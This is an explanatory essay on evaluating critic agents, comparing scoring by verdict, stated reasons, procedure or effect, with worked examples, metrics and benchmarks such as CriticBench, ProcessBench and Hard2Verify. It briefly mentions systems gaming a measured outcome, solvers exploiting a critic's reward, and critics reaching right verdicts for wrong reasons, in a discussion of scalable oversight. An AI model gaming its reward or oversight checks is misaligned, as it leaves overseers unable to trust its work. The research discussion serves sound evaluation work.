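# How to evaluate critic agents: scoring the verdict, the reasons, the procedure or the effect

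## What a critic agent does and what there is to measure

A critic agent is a language model that reviews the work of another model, or its own, and reports what is wrong with it. Some critics only read and write text, while others work as agents, with tools to open files, run code or search the web. The solver is the model whose work the critic reviews, and the critique is everything the critic returns. A critique normally contains reasons and a verdict. The verdict is the final judgment on the work, which can be "correct" or "incorrect", a grade, or a preference for one of two answers.

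A word problem in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows the parts. Heather buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack. The shop has a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and she has a $2 coupon. How many cents does each razor cost? The solver, Google's PaLM 2, counted eight razors, charged Heather for both packs, took off the coupon to reach $6, and answered 75 cents. The critic (also PaLM 2, so this is self-critique) pointed out that the second pack is free. Heather therefore pays $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each, and the critic's verdict was "incorrect".

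Both parts of that critique are right. A second critic might also conclude "incorrect" but object that the solver forgot the coupon. Its verdict would be right and its reason false, because the solver did subtract the $2. A solver that acted on this advice would subtract the coupon twice and arrive at 50 cents. Whether this "coupon critique" deserves full, partial or no marks depends on what one wants to know about a critic.

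### What critics are for

The simplest use of a critic agent is to check another agent's work before anyone accepts it. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents running inside a harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. When the agent tries to finish, the harness starts a separate critic in a fresh context and gives it the task and access to the workspace. The critic can run its own checks but cannot change the work. The harness sends the critic's findings back to the agent so it can fix the problems. Across seven coding models, four versions of this setup raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13 to 25% more.

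Commercial products have a similar design. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, describe a critic in Google's coding agent Jules that flags problems in a finished patch and leaves the fixing to Jules. They trace the idea to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one component acts and another evaluates the action. There the evaluation updates both components, but in Jules it changes only the next draft.

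Critics also supply rewards in training. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model judges its own answers one criterion at a time. The judge receives the task and the response but never the solver's chain of thought. It reasons briefly and then gives a verdict. Only the verdict enters the reward, so the coupon critique and the genuine one would train the solver identically.

A third use is helping people oversee models whose output they cannot check unaided. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and *Critique-RL* (2025) describes critique as a key technique for it. Part of the difficulty is volume. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. A person who receives a critique needs a reason they can look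 up and confirm, because the verdict "incorrect" alone leaves them with most of the checking still to do.

A critic that is good for one purpose may be poor for another. Trębacz and colleagues say that over-sensitivity is acceptable in a checker that supplies training rewards, because it is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, but that busy engineers will stop reading an over-sensitive reviewer's comments.

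### Two questions inside "process" and "outcome"

The usual terms for what an evaluation examines, "process" and "outcome", come from an older discussion about training solvers. The research organisation Ought (2022) argued that developers should supervise the steps of a system's reasoning rather than its results, for two reasons. Data on results is expensive or even impossible to collect for long-horizon tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades. A system optimised for a measured result will also eventually have an incentive to game the measure.

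Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) took up this framing at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, and ran the first comprehensive comparison on a language task. They used GSM8K, the collection of school word problems that the razors come from. Some models learned only from whether the final number was right, and others learned from worked steps. Both kinds got a similar share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for outcomes and 22.3% for steps in the simplest comparison. Among problems with a correct final answer, the model trained on outcomes had at least one wrong step in 19.8% of cases, against 11.4% for the model trained on steps, though these figures are noisy because the annotators often disagreed. One such solution, about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, includes the phrase "goes out 6 face masks every day"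 but still reaches the correct answer of 12 masks in two days.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues scaled up process supervision using human labels on individual steps, and found it clearly better than outcome supervision on harder mathematics. Later researchers have tried to avoid the expense of these labels. One method, described in *LeanPRM* (2026), samples many continuations from a given step and rates the step by how often they reach the right answer. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small critic trained only on final outcomes located wrong steps better than a much larger model trained on step labels.

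In all of this, "process" meant the solver's process. A critic has a process too, so "process evaluation with a critic" might mean that the critic examines the solver's steps or that somebody examines the critic's steps. What the critic examines and what its evaluator scores are separate choices, and any option for one can be combined with any option for the other.

Existing studies cover all four combinations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give critics two finished responses to compare. They measure how often the critic prefers the same response as the human experts and, separately, what share of the experts' reasons it recovers. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, have an agent follow a coding agent's whole working process, but they measure the judge by how often it agrees with human experts, which is about 90% of the time, against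 70% for an ordinary language-model judge. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has the critic read a solution step by step and gives credit only if the critic finds the wrong step and corrects it in a way that leads to a valid solution.

| | The score counts the verdict | The score counts how the critic reached it |
|---|---|---|
| **The critic sees the final answer** | Razors: it sees "75 cents" and returns "incorrect". Study: agreement with experts' preferences in Wang and colleagues | Razors: it sees "75 cents" and must show that eight razors for $2 cost 25 cents each. Study: share of experts' reasons recovered in Wang and colleagues |
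| **The critic sees the steps** | Razors: it reads the working and returns "incorrect". Study: agreement with experts in Zhuge and colleagues | Razors: it must find the line that charges for the free pack and say why the line is wrong. Study: error plus valid correction in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities* |

It is easy to confuse one row or column with another. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking whether research agents follow a proper protocol, for instance whether they opened a source or merely recalled a fact. A judge model evaluates the solver's process by reading the agent's entire record and answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions. To evaluate the judge, however, the study compares its answers with those of human annotators (they agree on 94 to 99% of the questions when GPT-4.1 is the judge). This comparison scores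 the judge's verdicts, regardless of how it reached them.

The information a critic receives affects how much it helps, and more is not always better. Zhang and colleagues found that critics that received the agent's full record helped more on Terminal-Bench than critics that received only its changes, but helped less on a set of visual and interactive tasks.

One popular measure falls between the columns. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a critic must name the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or declare the whole solution correct. Locating an error gives more information than a verdict but doesn't explain what is wrong. The coupon critique could point to the right line of the razor solution, the one that computes $6, and still be wrong about why it is faulty. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities* reports a case in which a critic picked the same faulty step as the human annotators in a problem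 about handshakes, then changed the answer to 22 when the correct answer was 12. For this reason, the paper's protocol also requires a working correction.

### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Scoring verdicts requires an answer key, a set of labels that the evaluator treats as true. Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers to problems like the razor problem, and the key labels 20 of the answers as flawed.

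| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed answers** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Sound answers** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the work that is flawed, here 20%. The hit rate is the share of flawed work that the critic flags, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound work that it flags, 8 out of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 16 out of 24, or two thirds. Many authors call the hit rate recall, and papers that treat valid work as the positive class report it as the true negative rate.

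Plain accuracy hides much of this. The critic above gives the right verdict on 88 answers, but a critic that passed everything would be right on 80. ProcessBench avoids the problem by taking the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on sound ones, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains. The accuracy on sound solutions is one minus the false alarm rate. The accuracy on flawed solutions is similar to the hit rate but stricter, since the critic must also find the right step. If the critic in the table found the right step in every flawed answer it caught, it would score 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 85%, while the critic that passed everything would score zero.

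Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the critic. Suppose the hit rate stays at 80% and the false alarm rate at 10%, but only 5% of the work is flawed. Out of 1,000 answers, the critic now catches 40 of the 50 flawed ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 70% of its flags are false. In *EngTrace*, a 2025 benchmark of engineering problems, the best step-scoring model tested was good at ranking steps from worse to better, yet three out of four flags it raised inside correct answers were false. Wrong steps are presumably rare in solutions that end up right, so even a modest false alarm rate is enough to make most flags false.

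Whether such a critic is worth reading depends on costs. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of a comment on code as

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking the comment) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a correct flag saves 30 minutes, checking any flag takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10 (the minutes are invented for illustration). When two thirds of its flags are correct, the critic saves nearly 12 minutes per flag. When the same critic reviews work with the 5% base rate, it loses about 3 minutes per flag.

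These calculations all assume that somebody knows which answers are flawed. Often nobody does, and we can observe only how much work the critic flags. Suppose it flags 20%. The critic could be perfect and 20% of the work flawed, or it could raise no false alarms but miss half the flaws when 40% of the work is flawed. All the work could also be sound and every flag false. The flag rate equals b × h + (1 − b) × f, where b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, and one observed number cannot determine three unknowns. Inferring a critic's quality from its verdicts is therefore an inverse problem, though that is not an established term in research on critics. Estimating a critic's quality without labels requires further information or assumptions.

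Published figures from working critics run into this problem. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that its Codex agent wrote entirely by itself, but how many of those pull requests contain a bug is unknown. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's pull requests now receive substantive comments, up from 16%, and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The low rate of findings marked incorrect suggests good precision, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses, because engineers mark only the findings it reports. Missed bugs are found only when someone checks the code again. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) found 51 cases in personal logs where a second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model reported a serious bug in 29 of them. This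 is still not a measured miss rate, because the logs come from one person and the second model is another critic that also raises false alarms.

### Four ways to score a critic

Verdict scoring uses hit rates and false alarm rates to measure how often the critic's verdicts match the answer key. Luo and colleagues score the razor critic this way in one of the three benchmarks named CriticBench. The critic must write out an analysis, but only its verdict, "incorrect", is compared with a label, so the coupon critique would earn the same point.

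Reason scoring would separate the two. It measures whether the flaws a critic names are real, whether the list is complete, and whether the flaws support the verdict. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that judging final answers and detecting wrong steps "measure different properties" and recommends reporting both.

Procedure scoring asks whether the critic carried out the prescribed checks, whatever it concluded. In the razor problem, the instructions might be to recompute the total and check each condition, including both the offer and the coupon. A critic could do all of that and still make a mistake in the division, or it could skip the checks and guess "incorrect".

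Effect scoring measures how much a critique improves the work, or how much more accurately a person judges the work after reading the critique. The accuracy gains on Terminal-Bench are one example. *Critique-RL* distinguishes a critic's discriminability, its ability to tell good work from bad, from its helpfulness to the solver. In the razor example, both critiques give the same correct verdict on the solver's answer of 75 cents, but the genuine critique gives the solver what it needs to reach 25 cents, while the coupon critique leads it to 50.

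## The case for scoring the verdict

Verdict scoring gives the coupon critique full marks. Researchers who score this way know that such cases exist, and accept them because no person or second model has to read the analysis. A short program can find the verdict in each critique, such as "incorrect" for the razor answer, compare it with the answer key and count the matches.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, defend scoring the verdict on practical grounds. A detailed grading scheme suits only particular tasks, they argue, and nobody can list in advance everything that people value in a review. Reliable human graders to apply the scheme are expensive. GPT-4, the obvious substitute at the time, makes errors and has biases, and a test graded by GPT-4 cannot measure how well GPT-4 critiques. The same problem arises for whichever model is currently the best critic, because no better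 model exists to grade its analysis. But a unit test or a known answer can check the verdicts of a critic of any strength. Lin and colleagues also hold that the critic's most important job in reasoning tasks is to judge whether there is an error.

Scoring verdicts also puts very different critics on one scale. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, covers judges that state a preference without explanation and reward models, which return only a number for each answer. Neither gives reasons that could be scored. Some uses of a critic also need only the verdict. Luo and colleagues had PaLM 2 answer each GSM8K problem 64 times and critique its own answers. Using only the verdicts from those critiques, they discarded the answers judged incorrect and took a majority vote among the rest. They applied this filter only where the answers disagreed most, and accuracy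 rose from 91.3% to 92.7%.

Scoring the verdict also lets us test whether a critic does better than chance. Suppose half of 3,234 answers are wrong and a critic tosses a coin for each. Its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. A critic that reaches 60% is more than eleven standard errors above chance, so it must be responding to something that separates sound answers from flawed ones. The score doesn't show whether the critic found the flaw or solved the problem itself and noticed that its answer differed.

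Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, use the same idea in training. Their model comments on each step of its own solution but earns the critique reward only when its last verdict, on the final answer, is correct. They expect this to improve the earlier comments too, because the model loses the reward when a false judgment leads to a wrong final verdict.

### Three benchmarks with one name

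Two benchmarks named CriticBench score critics by their verdicts. Luo and colleagues at Google published one in 2023, and Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University published the other in 2024. Lan and colleagues also used the name in 2024, for a benchmark they later renamed CriticEval, which also grades the written critique.

Luo and colleagues wanted a test that needed no human labelling, so they chose questions whose answers a program can check. They took word problems from GSM8K, programming tasks with unit tests from HumanEval, and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. PaLM 2 models of several sizes answered each question 64 times, or 100 times for the programming tasks, producing about 780,000 answers.

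Most of those answers would make poor test items, because an obvious mistake doesn't separate a strong critic from a weak one. The first round of filtering kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question and model, about 15,000 in all. For the incorrect answers, the researchers looked for "convincing wrong answers". If 50 of 100 attempts give the right answer, 40 agree on one wrong answer and 10 on another, they draw from the 40. For code, they drew from the programs that passed the most unit tests without passing all of them. They also favoured answers with more reasoning steps, partly because a correct answer with a longer derivation is less likely to be right by accident. They dropped the two smallest models because their answers were very poor.

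The second cut selected questions by how certain the solver was. For each question, Luo and colleagues divided the number of right answers by the number of times the most common wrong answer appeared. A very high ratio means the question is easy. A ratio near zero means the question is too hard or its official answer is wrong, so this step also helps remove questions with wrong official answers. They kept questions with a ratio near 1, which for GSM8K meant between about 0.35 and 1.41. The razor problem has a ratio of 0.93, which means PaLM 2 gave the right answer almost as often as its most common wrong one. Programs can't be grouped into identical answers this way, so for code the researchers compared the numbers of passing and failing programs and removed only the easier tasks.

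The final benchmark has 3,234 items, exactly half of them wrong. The filtering strengthens the case for verdict scoring, since a critic can't do well just by rejecting answers that look careless. But a critic's accuracy on this set doesn't predict its accuracy on ordinary work, because the difficulty is matched to PaLM 2 and the 50% base rate is a design choice.

The results are now of historical interest. In 2023, medium-sized and smaller models performed at about chance, and the largest PaLM 2 model judged code correctly 54.1% of the time, without being able to run it. On TruthfulQA, PaLM 2 models of every size were close to chance when they reviewed their own answers. Luo and colleagues suspected that the false belief behind a wrong answer also leads the model to misjudge that answer, whereas a model can catch an arithmetic slip by checking again.

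### Whether the verdict can stand in for the analysis

Luo and colleagues ignore the critic's written analysis. They argue that the accuracy of the verdict can serve as a proxy for the quality of the analysis, because earlier studies found a strong correlation between the accuracy of a model's chain of thought and that of its final answer.

The studies they cite are about solvers, and the argument is weaker for critics. A solver that reasons badly about the razors can reach many different wrong prices, but a critic that reasons badly has only two verdicts to choose from and will often pick the right one. Suppose, as a rough model, that a critic analyses some answers soundly, judges all of those correctly, and tosses a coin for the rest. If its accuracy is 70%, it analysed only 40% of the answers soundly and guessed right on another 30%, so three in seven of its correct verdicts are luck.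 At 95% accuracy, the lucky share falls to about one in nineteen. Real critics don't split so neatly into sound analysis and guessing, but the model suggests that correct verdicts are least reliable as a proxy for sound reasoning when the critic is weak, as nearly all critics were in 2023.

Even for solvers, the correlation between correct answers and sound reasoning weakens as problems get harder. In *ProcessBench*, human annotators checked the steps of solutions with correct final answers. They found a faulty step in 3.5% of these solutions for GSM8K and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems.

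Some newer studies test critics directly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has models judge both the individual steps and the final success of agents that use tools. Models that judge final success well also tend to judge steps well, as Luo and colleagues would predict. But some models that judge final success about equally well differ markedly in how accurately they judge the steps.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) show how large such differences can be in *Hard2Verify*. They had experts label every step in 200 solutions to recent competition problems, mostly open-ended ones such as proofs, and then tested 29 critics and step-scoring models. When judging whether a whole solution is correct, the open models gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B tie at 83.9 on the average of their accuracy on sound solutions and their accuracy on flawed ones. When they must name the first wrong step, the larger model scores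 64.0 and the smaller one 46.1. Part of this gap comes from the prompt. It shrinks to about three points if the location of the error is read from each model's own step-by-step labels, the same ones used for the verdict.

So the proxy works reasonably well for comparing critics of very different strength, but much less well for choosing between two that are close, and it doesn't help in judging a single critique. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of training, where a reward based only on the verdict cannot distinguish critiques of different quality that reach the same conclusion. The most direct way to check the premise is to have people read the analyses behind correct verdicts, as people did in a later audit of CriticBench critiques.

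### The critic that calls everything wrong

Lin and colleagues' benchmark is broader than Google's. It draws on 15 datasets covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Eight models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT families supplied its 3,825 answers. The researchers tested 17 models as critics.

Their answer key takes the reasoning into account as well as the final answer. A program first compared each answer with the official one, then GPT-4 examined it in more detail, and people settled the disagreements. This catches right answers with wrong reasoning. One question asks how long two machines need to make 10 yo-yos if one produces a yo-yo every 6 minutes and the other every 9. The correct choice is C, 36 minutes. The solver worked out 60 minutes for one machine and 90 for the other, then arrived at 120 and wrote "The answer is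 C) 120". The program accepted the letter, but GPT-4 rejected the solution, and the final label is "wrong". Another answer is a function that should pick out words whose length is a prime number. It checks only for lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 7, which passes every unit test but would miss a word of eleven letters. Its final label is also "wrong".

This improves on a key based only on answers, because a critic must now notice faulty reasoning to get the verdict right. But nobody checks the reasons the critic gives. The key is also less independent than the argument for verdict scoring suggests. People reviewed only the cases where the program and GPT-4 disagreed, so an error that both made would stay in the key, and GPT-4 was later one of the critics tested.

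For the score itself, Lin and colleagues treat "wrong" as the positive class and use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the hit rate). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a critic needs both to be high to score well. Lin and colleagues chose F1 partly to handle class imbalance.

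It deals with that problem badly. In their benchmark 51.63% of the answers are wrong. A critic that guesses at random has a precision of 51.63% and a recall of 50%, which gives an F1 of 50.8, and this is the baseline against which the paper compares every model. Now take a critic that calls every answer wrong without reading it. Its precision is still 51.63%, but its recall is 100%:

F1 = 2 × 0.5163 × 1 / (0.5163 + 1) = 1.0326 / 1.5163 ≈ 68.1%.

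A critic that doesn't examine the answers would score higher than every tested model except GPT-4 and, under one of three prompts, GPT-3.5. The chat version of LLaMA-2-70B scored 67.6, reported as nearly 17 points better than guessing but slightly below this critic's score. In mathematics, where about two thirds of the answers are wrong, the same critic would score 79.9. GPT-4 scored 92.6 there, and no other model scored above 73.

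A critic that calls everything wrong scores 2b / (1 + b), where b is the share of answers that are flawed. It would score 33 on a set with 20% flawed answers and 89 on a set with 80%. The score depends just as much on which class is treated as positive. If Lin and colleagues had made "correct" the positive class, this critic would score zero, and one that calls everything correct would score 65.

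F1 therefore partly measures how readily a critic objects. Vicuna-13B flagged 22% of the answers when prompted for a verdict alone, and under 5% when prompted for an analysis first. Its F1 fell from 41.0 to 11.8, but the drop does not simply reflect a loss of judgment, because with so few flags the score could not have exceeded about 17 even if every flag had been right.

### The defenders' reply: use better metrics

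A defender of verdict scoring can accept all of this and blame the formula. The verdicts contain enough information to expose an empty critic, provided the score looks separately at sound and flawed work. Balanced F1, the ProcessBench score described earlier, does this by taking the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on sound work and its accuracy on flawed work. The critic that calls everything wrong is 100% accurate on flawed work and 0% accurate on sound work, so its balanced F1 is zero. ProcessBench uses the name "F1". Pandit and colleagues added "balanced" to prevent confusion, but some papers still use the old name, including *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026).

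The table below compares the measures on a set with the same share of wrong answers as Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two accuracies. The last row shows the critic from the earlier example.

| Critic | Accuracy | F1 ("wrong" positive) | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything wrong | 51.6 | 68.1 | 50 | 0 |
| Calls everything correct | 48.4 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
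| Tosses a coin | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50 | 50 |
| Hit rate 80%, false alarm rate 10% | 84.8 | 84.5 | 85 | 84.7 |

The failure that balanced F1 exposes is usually leniency. An early version of the model that Xu and colleagues trained accepted 98.8% of correct answers but rejected only 11.4% of incorrect ones, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The ordinary average of these figures is about 55, which looks slightly better than chance, but the model's balanced F1 averaged only 20.0. Llama-3.3-70B is a more extreme case on Hard2Verify. When asked to name the first error, it has a balanced accuracy of 49.4 and a balanced F1 of 2.5. These scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues report that, in general, the weaker a critic is, the closer it comes to calling everything correct.

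Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer a different metric because they want to use a judge to compare how often different models fail. By the earlier formula for the flag rate, the gap between two solvers' flag rates is (h − f) times the true gap in their shares of flawed work, where h is the judge's hit rate and f is its false alarm rate. With the last critic in the table as the judge, for example, solvers with 30% and 20% flawed work have flag rates of 31% and 24%, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. In medical testing, h − f is known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J.

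Collot and colleagues checked the argument with 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models to rank. Balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They also reject chance-corrected agreement because it depends on the base rate, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes recommend it in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). Their preferred measure, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. On MT-Bench, where judges compare two chatbot answers and are scored against human preferences, an agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

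The right metric depends on the use, as one of Collot and colleagues' cases shows. On a set with 8.3% violations, judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless items. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. A has the higher balanced accuracy and B the higher F1, and A is the better judge for comparing models. But only 32% of A's flags are correct, against 41% of B's. With the invented figures from the earlier code-review example, a person who reads every flag loses about two minutes per flag with A and gains more than one minute with B.

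Test design matters as much as the formula. A judge that always prefers the first of two answers is like a critic that calls everything wrong. The original RewardBench, a widely used test for judges that compare two answers, lists the better answer first in every pair, so Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order before testing. They also found that a judge can be very consistent and still biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts on a second run, yet its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 points from an even split.

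These repairs answer the objection about empty critics well, but they don't address the coupon critique, whose verdict is scored as correct under all of these formulas.

### What verdict tests show in 2026

The best critics may also have become too good for these tests to rank, and on the older tests they largely have. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges in March and April 2026. Scores on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, still ranged widely, from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 95.6%, only about three items behind Gemini, and ranks first by kappa, so the test can no longer show which of the two is better. Gemini missed only about 13 items. To keep the comparison even, the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in Gemini and six other models, and the results with reasoning could be different.

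On the original RewardBench, the top seven judges are within 2.7 points of each other by kappa. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), built largely from new human prompts, is harder, and models score about 20 points lower on average. Part of the drop presumably comes from the format, since most of the 1,865 cases offer one good answer and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Malik and colleagues also report that scores on the new test correlate strongly with how useful a reward model is in later applications. This is good evidence for verdict scoring because it connects the verdicts to something people want from a critic. Longer texts also leave room for improvement, at least for models from 2025. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.6.

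Verdicts are good or bad only relative to a particular answer key, so a high rank on one test does not guarantee a high rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose key records what people preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose key records what is correct.

Tests of step-checking have followed a similar course. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that when ProcessBench appeared in late 2024, the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about level with GPT-4o and behind o1-mini. A year later, *OPV* (2025) found that most models with long reasoning scored above 90% at detecting whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error. The flawed solutions come from older models that did not reason at length, and their mistakes tend to be elementary. Most open models still had trouble locating the error, so location remained an informative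 test after the verdict alone had stopped being one.

Hard2Verify restored some of the difficulty by using solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The step-scoring model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The test also separated the leading critics available in October 2025. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. On whole solutions the gap was much smaller, 89.5 against 85.5.

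Because of that difficulty, experts spent more than 500 hours on 200 solutions, or over two and a half hours on each. Luo and colleagues could label 780,000 answers automatically because every question had an answer that a program could check, but most of the problems in Hard2Verify have no such answer. A program can still mark the critic's verdicts there instantly, but only after people have done the slow reading that verdict scoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

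## The case for scoring the stated reasons

Reason scoring takes away most of the marks that verdict scoring gives the coupon critique, because the critique's explanation is false. The case for scoring reasons rests on three claims:

1. People and models act on the reasons in a critique, and not only on its verdict.
2. A critic can get a yes-or-no verdict right by guessing.
3. A critic that is right for a bad reason will fail when the surface cues change.

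Any one of these would be a reason to look beyond the verdict, though the evidence for them is not equally good.

### Why a correct verdict may not be enough

In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models revise flawed answers to mathematics and coding problems. With only an instruction to improve the answer, 14.4% of the revisions were correct on average. The figure was 13.0% with critiques that the models had written themselves, and 43.7% with critiques that people had checked and corrected. The models knew in every case that they had to revise the answer, so the gain came from the content of the better critiques. However, GPT-4 had drafted those critiques with access to the correct solution, which gave them an advantage.

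A bad reason can mislead people too. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for a machine-learning experiment, one from a published paper and the other a copy with one planted flaw. The models could write persuasive arguments even when they picked the flawed copy, so the paper warns against trusting a model reviewer just because it scores well on a benchmark.

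On the same test, a coin toss picks the sounder proposal half the time. Ebadian and colleagues lower this rate to 25% by showing each pair in both orders and giving credit only if the model is right twice. Reasons are much harder to guess. A critic can find the altered passage by comparing the two texts, but it still has to explain why the alteration spoils the experiment, and there are far more than two possible explanations. Reading the reasons also reveals verdicts that rest on inconsistent judgments. In one pair, the tampered proposal left certain failures out of its win rate. A model called this omission a red flag when it saw the original proposal first, and praised it when it saw the original second.

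A critic that relies on surface cues can score well on a test set and still generalize poorly. Suppose a critic always picks the longer of two answers, and the better answer is longer in 75% of the test pairs, so the critic scores 75%. A second critic checks the facts and is also right in 75% of the pairs, whatever the lengths of the answers. If solvers then start to pad their answers, so that the better answer is longer only half the time, the first critic drops to 50% and the second stays at 75%. We should expect this kind of shift when a critic supplies the reward in training, because the solver learns to produce whatever the critic rewards.

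Wang and colleagues use this argument to explain why reward models can do well on fixed test sets but give poor guidance in training. They call the problem "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only reaching the right label for the wrong reason. Elsewhere in AI safety, the term refers to a system that only appears to share its developers' goals. Wang and colleagues also found that judges they trained on both reasons and verdicts did better on two other benchmarks than judges trained on verdicts alone.

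Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some further support in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They planted errors in answers and checked whether a judge that picked the better answer had also identified the relevant error. On a hard subset, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an adequate reason for 83.3% of its correct verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 44.4%, although the two are close in broad capability. Flash was also worse at noticing answers that claimed too much (72.4% against 90.8%). These results match the argument's prediction, but they cover only one pair of models.

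The argument from generalization has a gap, because it concerns the reasons that actually produce a verdict, and an evaluator can read only the reasons the critic states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation often justifies a verdict the model has already reached. For example, a critic could judge by length and then justify its verdict by citing accuracy. The argument about what users do with a critique doesn't have this weakness, because users also see only the stated reasons. It therefore seems the safer basis for scoring reasons.

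### Checking a critique claim by claim

To score reasons, an evaluator has to turn a paragraph of criticism into a number. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, do this with a method called MetaCritique, which has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the original question and a reference critique of the solver's answer.
2. GPT-4 splits both the reference critique and the critique under test into atomic claims, the smallest statements that make sense alone.
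3. GPT-4 labels each claim. It checks whether the claims in the tested critique are true, and whether the tested critique states or implies each claim in the reference critique.

The labels give two scores, which the method combines with the usual F1 formula:

precision = true claims in the tested critique / all claims in the tested critique

recall = reference claims that the tested critique covers / all reference claims

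The coupon critique might split into three claims: the answer is wrong, the solver forgot the coupon, and each razor costs 50 cents. Only the first is true, so precision is 1/3. A reference critique might contain four claims: the answer is wrong, the second pack is free, Heather pays $2 in all, and each razor costs 25 cents. The coupon critique covers only the first, so recall is 1/4 and F1 is 2/7, or about 29%. The genuine critique would score 100%.

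Precision and recall also show how a critic fails. Sun and colleagues collected human and model critiques of 100 flawed answers and had students label the claims in them. The people made 3.3 claims per critique and the models made 8.1. About 88% of the people's claims were true, compared with 72% of the models', but the people covered slightly less of the reference critiques (49% compared with 53%). A developer would fix false claims and omissions differently, and a single verdict score cannot separate them.

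Oddly, the method can score a critique with the wrong verdict well above one with the right verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the solver had to work out whether Kevin or Nick is an injured athlete confined to bed, given that Kevin is more physically versatile. It chose Kevin, though its explanation said that Nick was the injured one. The critic, Vicuna-33B, wrongly declared the answer correct and complained that the justification was unclear. Five of the seven claims in this critique are true, including the claim that Nick is injured and in bed, and the critique covers two of the five reference claims. Its F1 is 20/39, or 51% (the paper prints 10/39, but the formula gives twice that), well above the score of the coupon critique, whose verdict is right.

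If every claim in a critique has the same weight, wrongly saying "the answer is correct" lowers the score no more than a mistaken quibble about style. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the verdict score separately or by weighting flaws by severity. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, reports recall separately for critical and minor flaws, so a long list of minor points cannot hide a missed critical flaw.

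### Grading a critique against a reference

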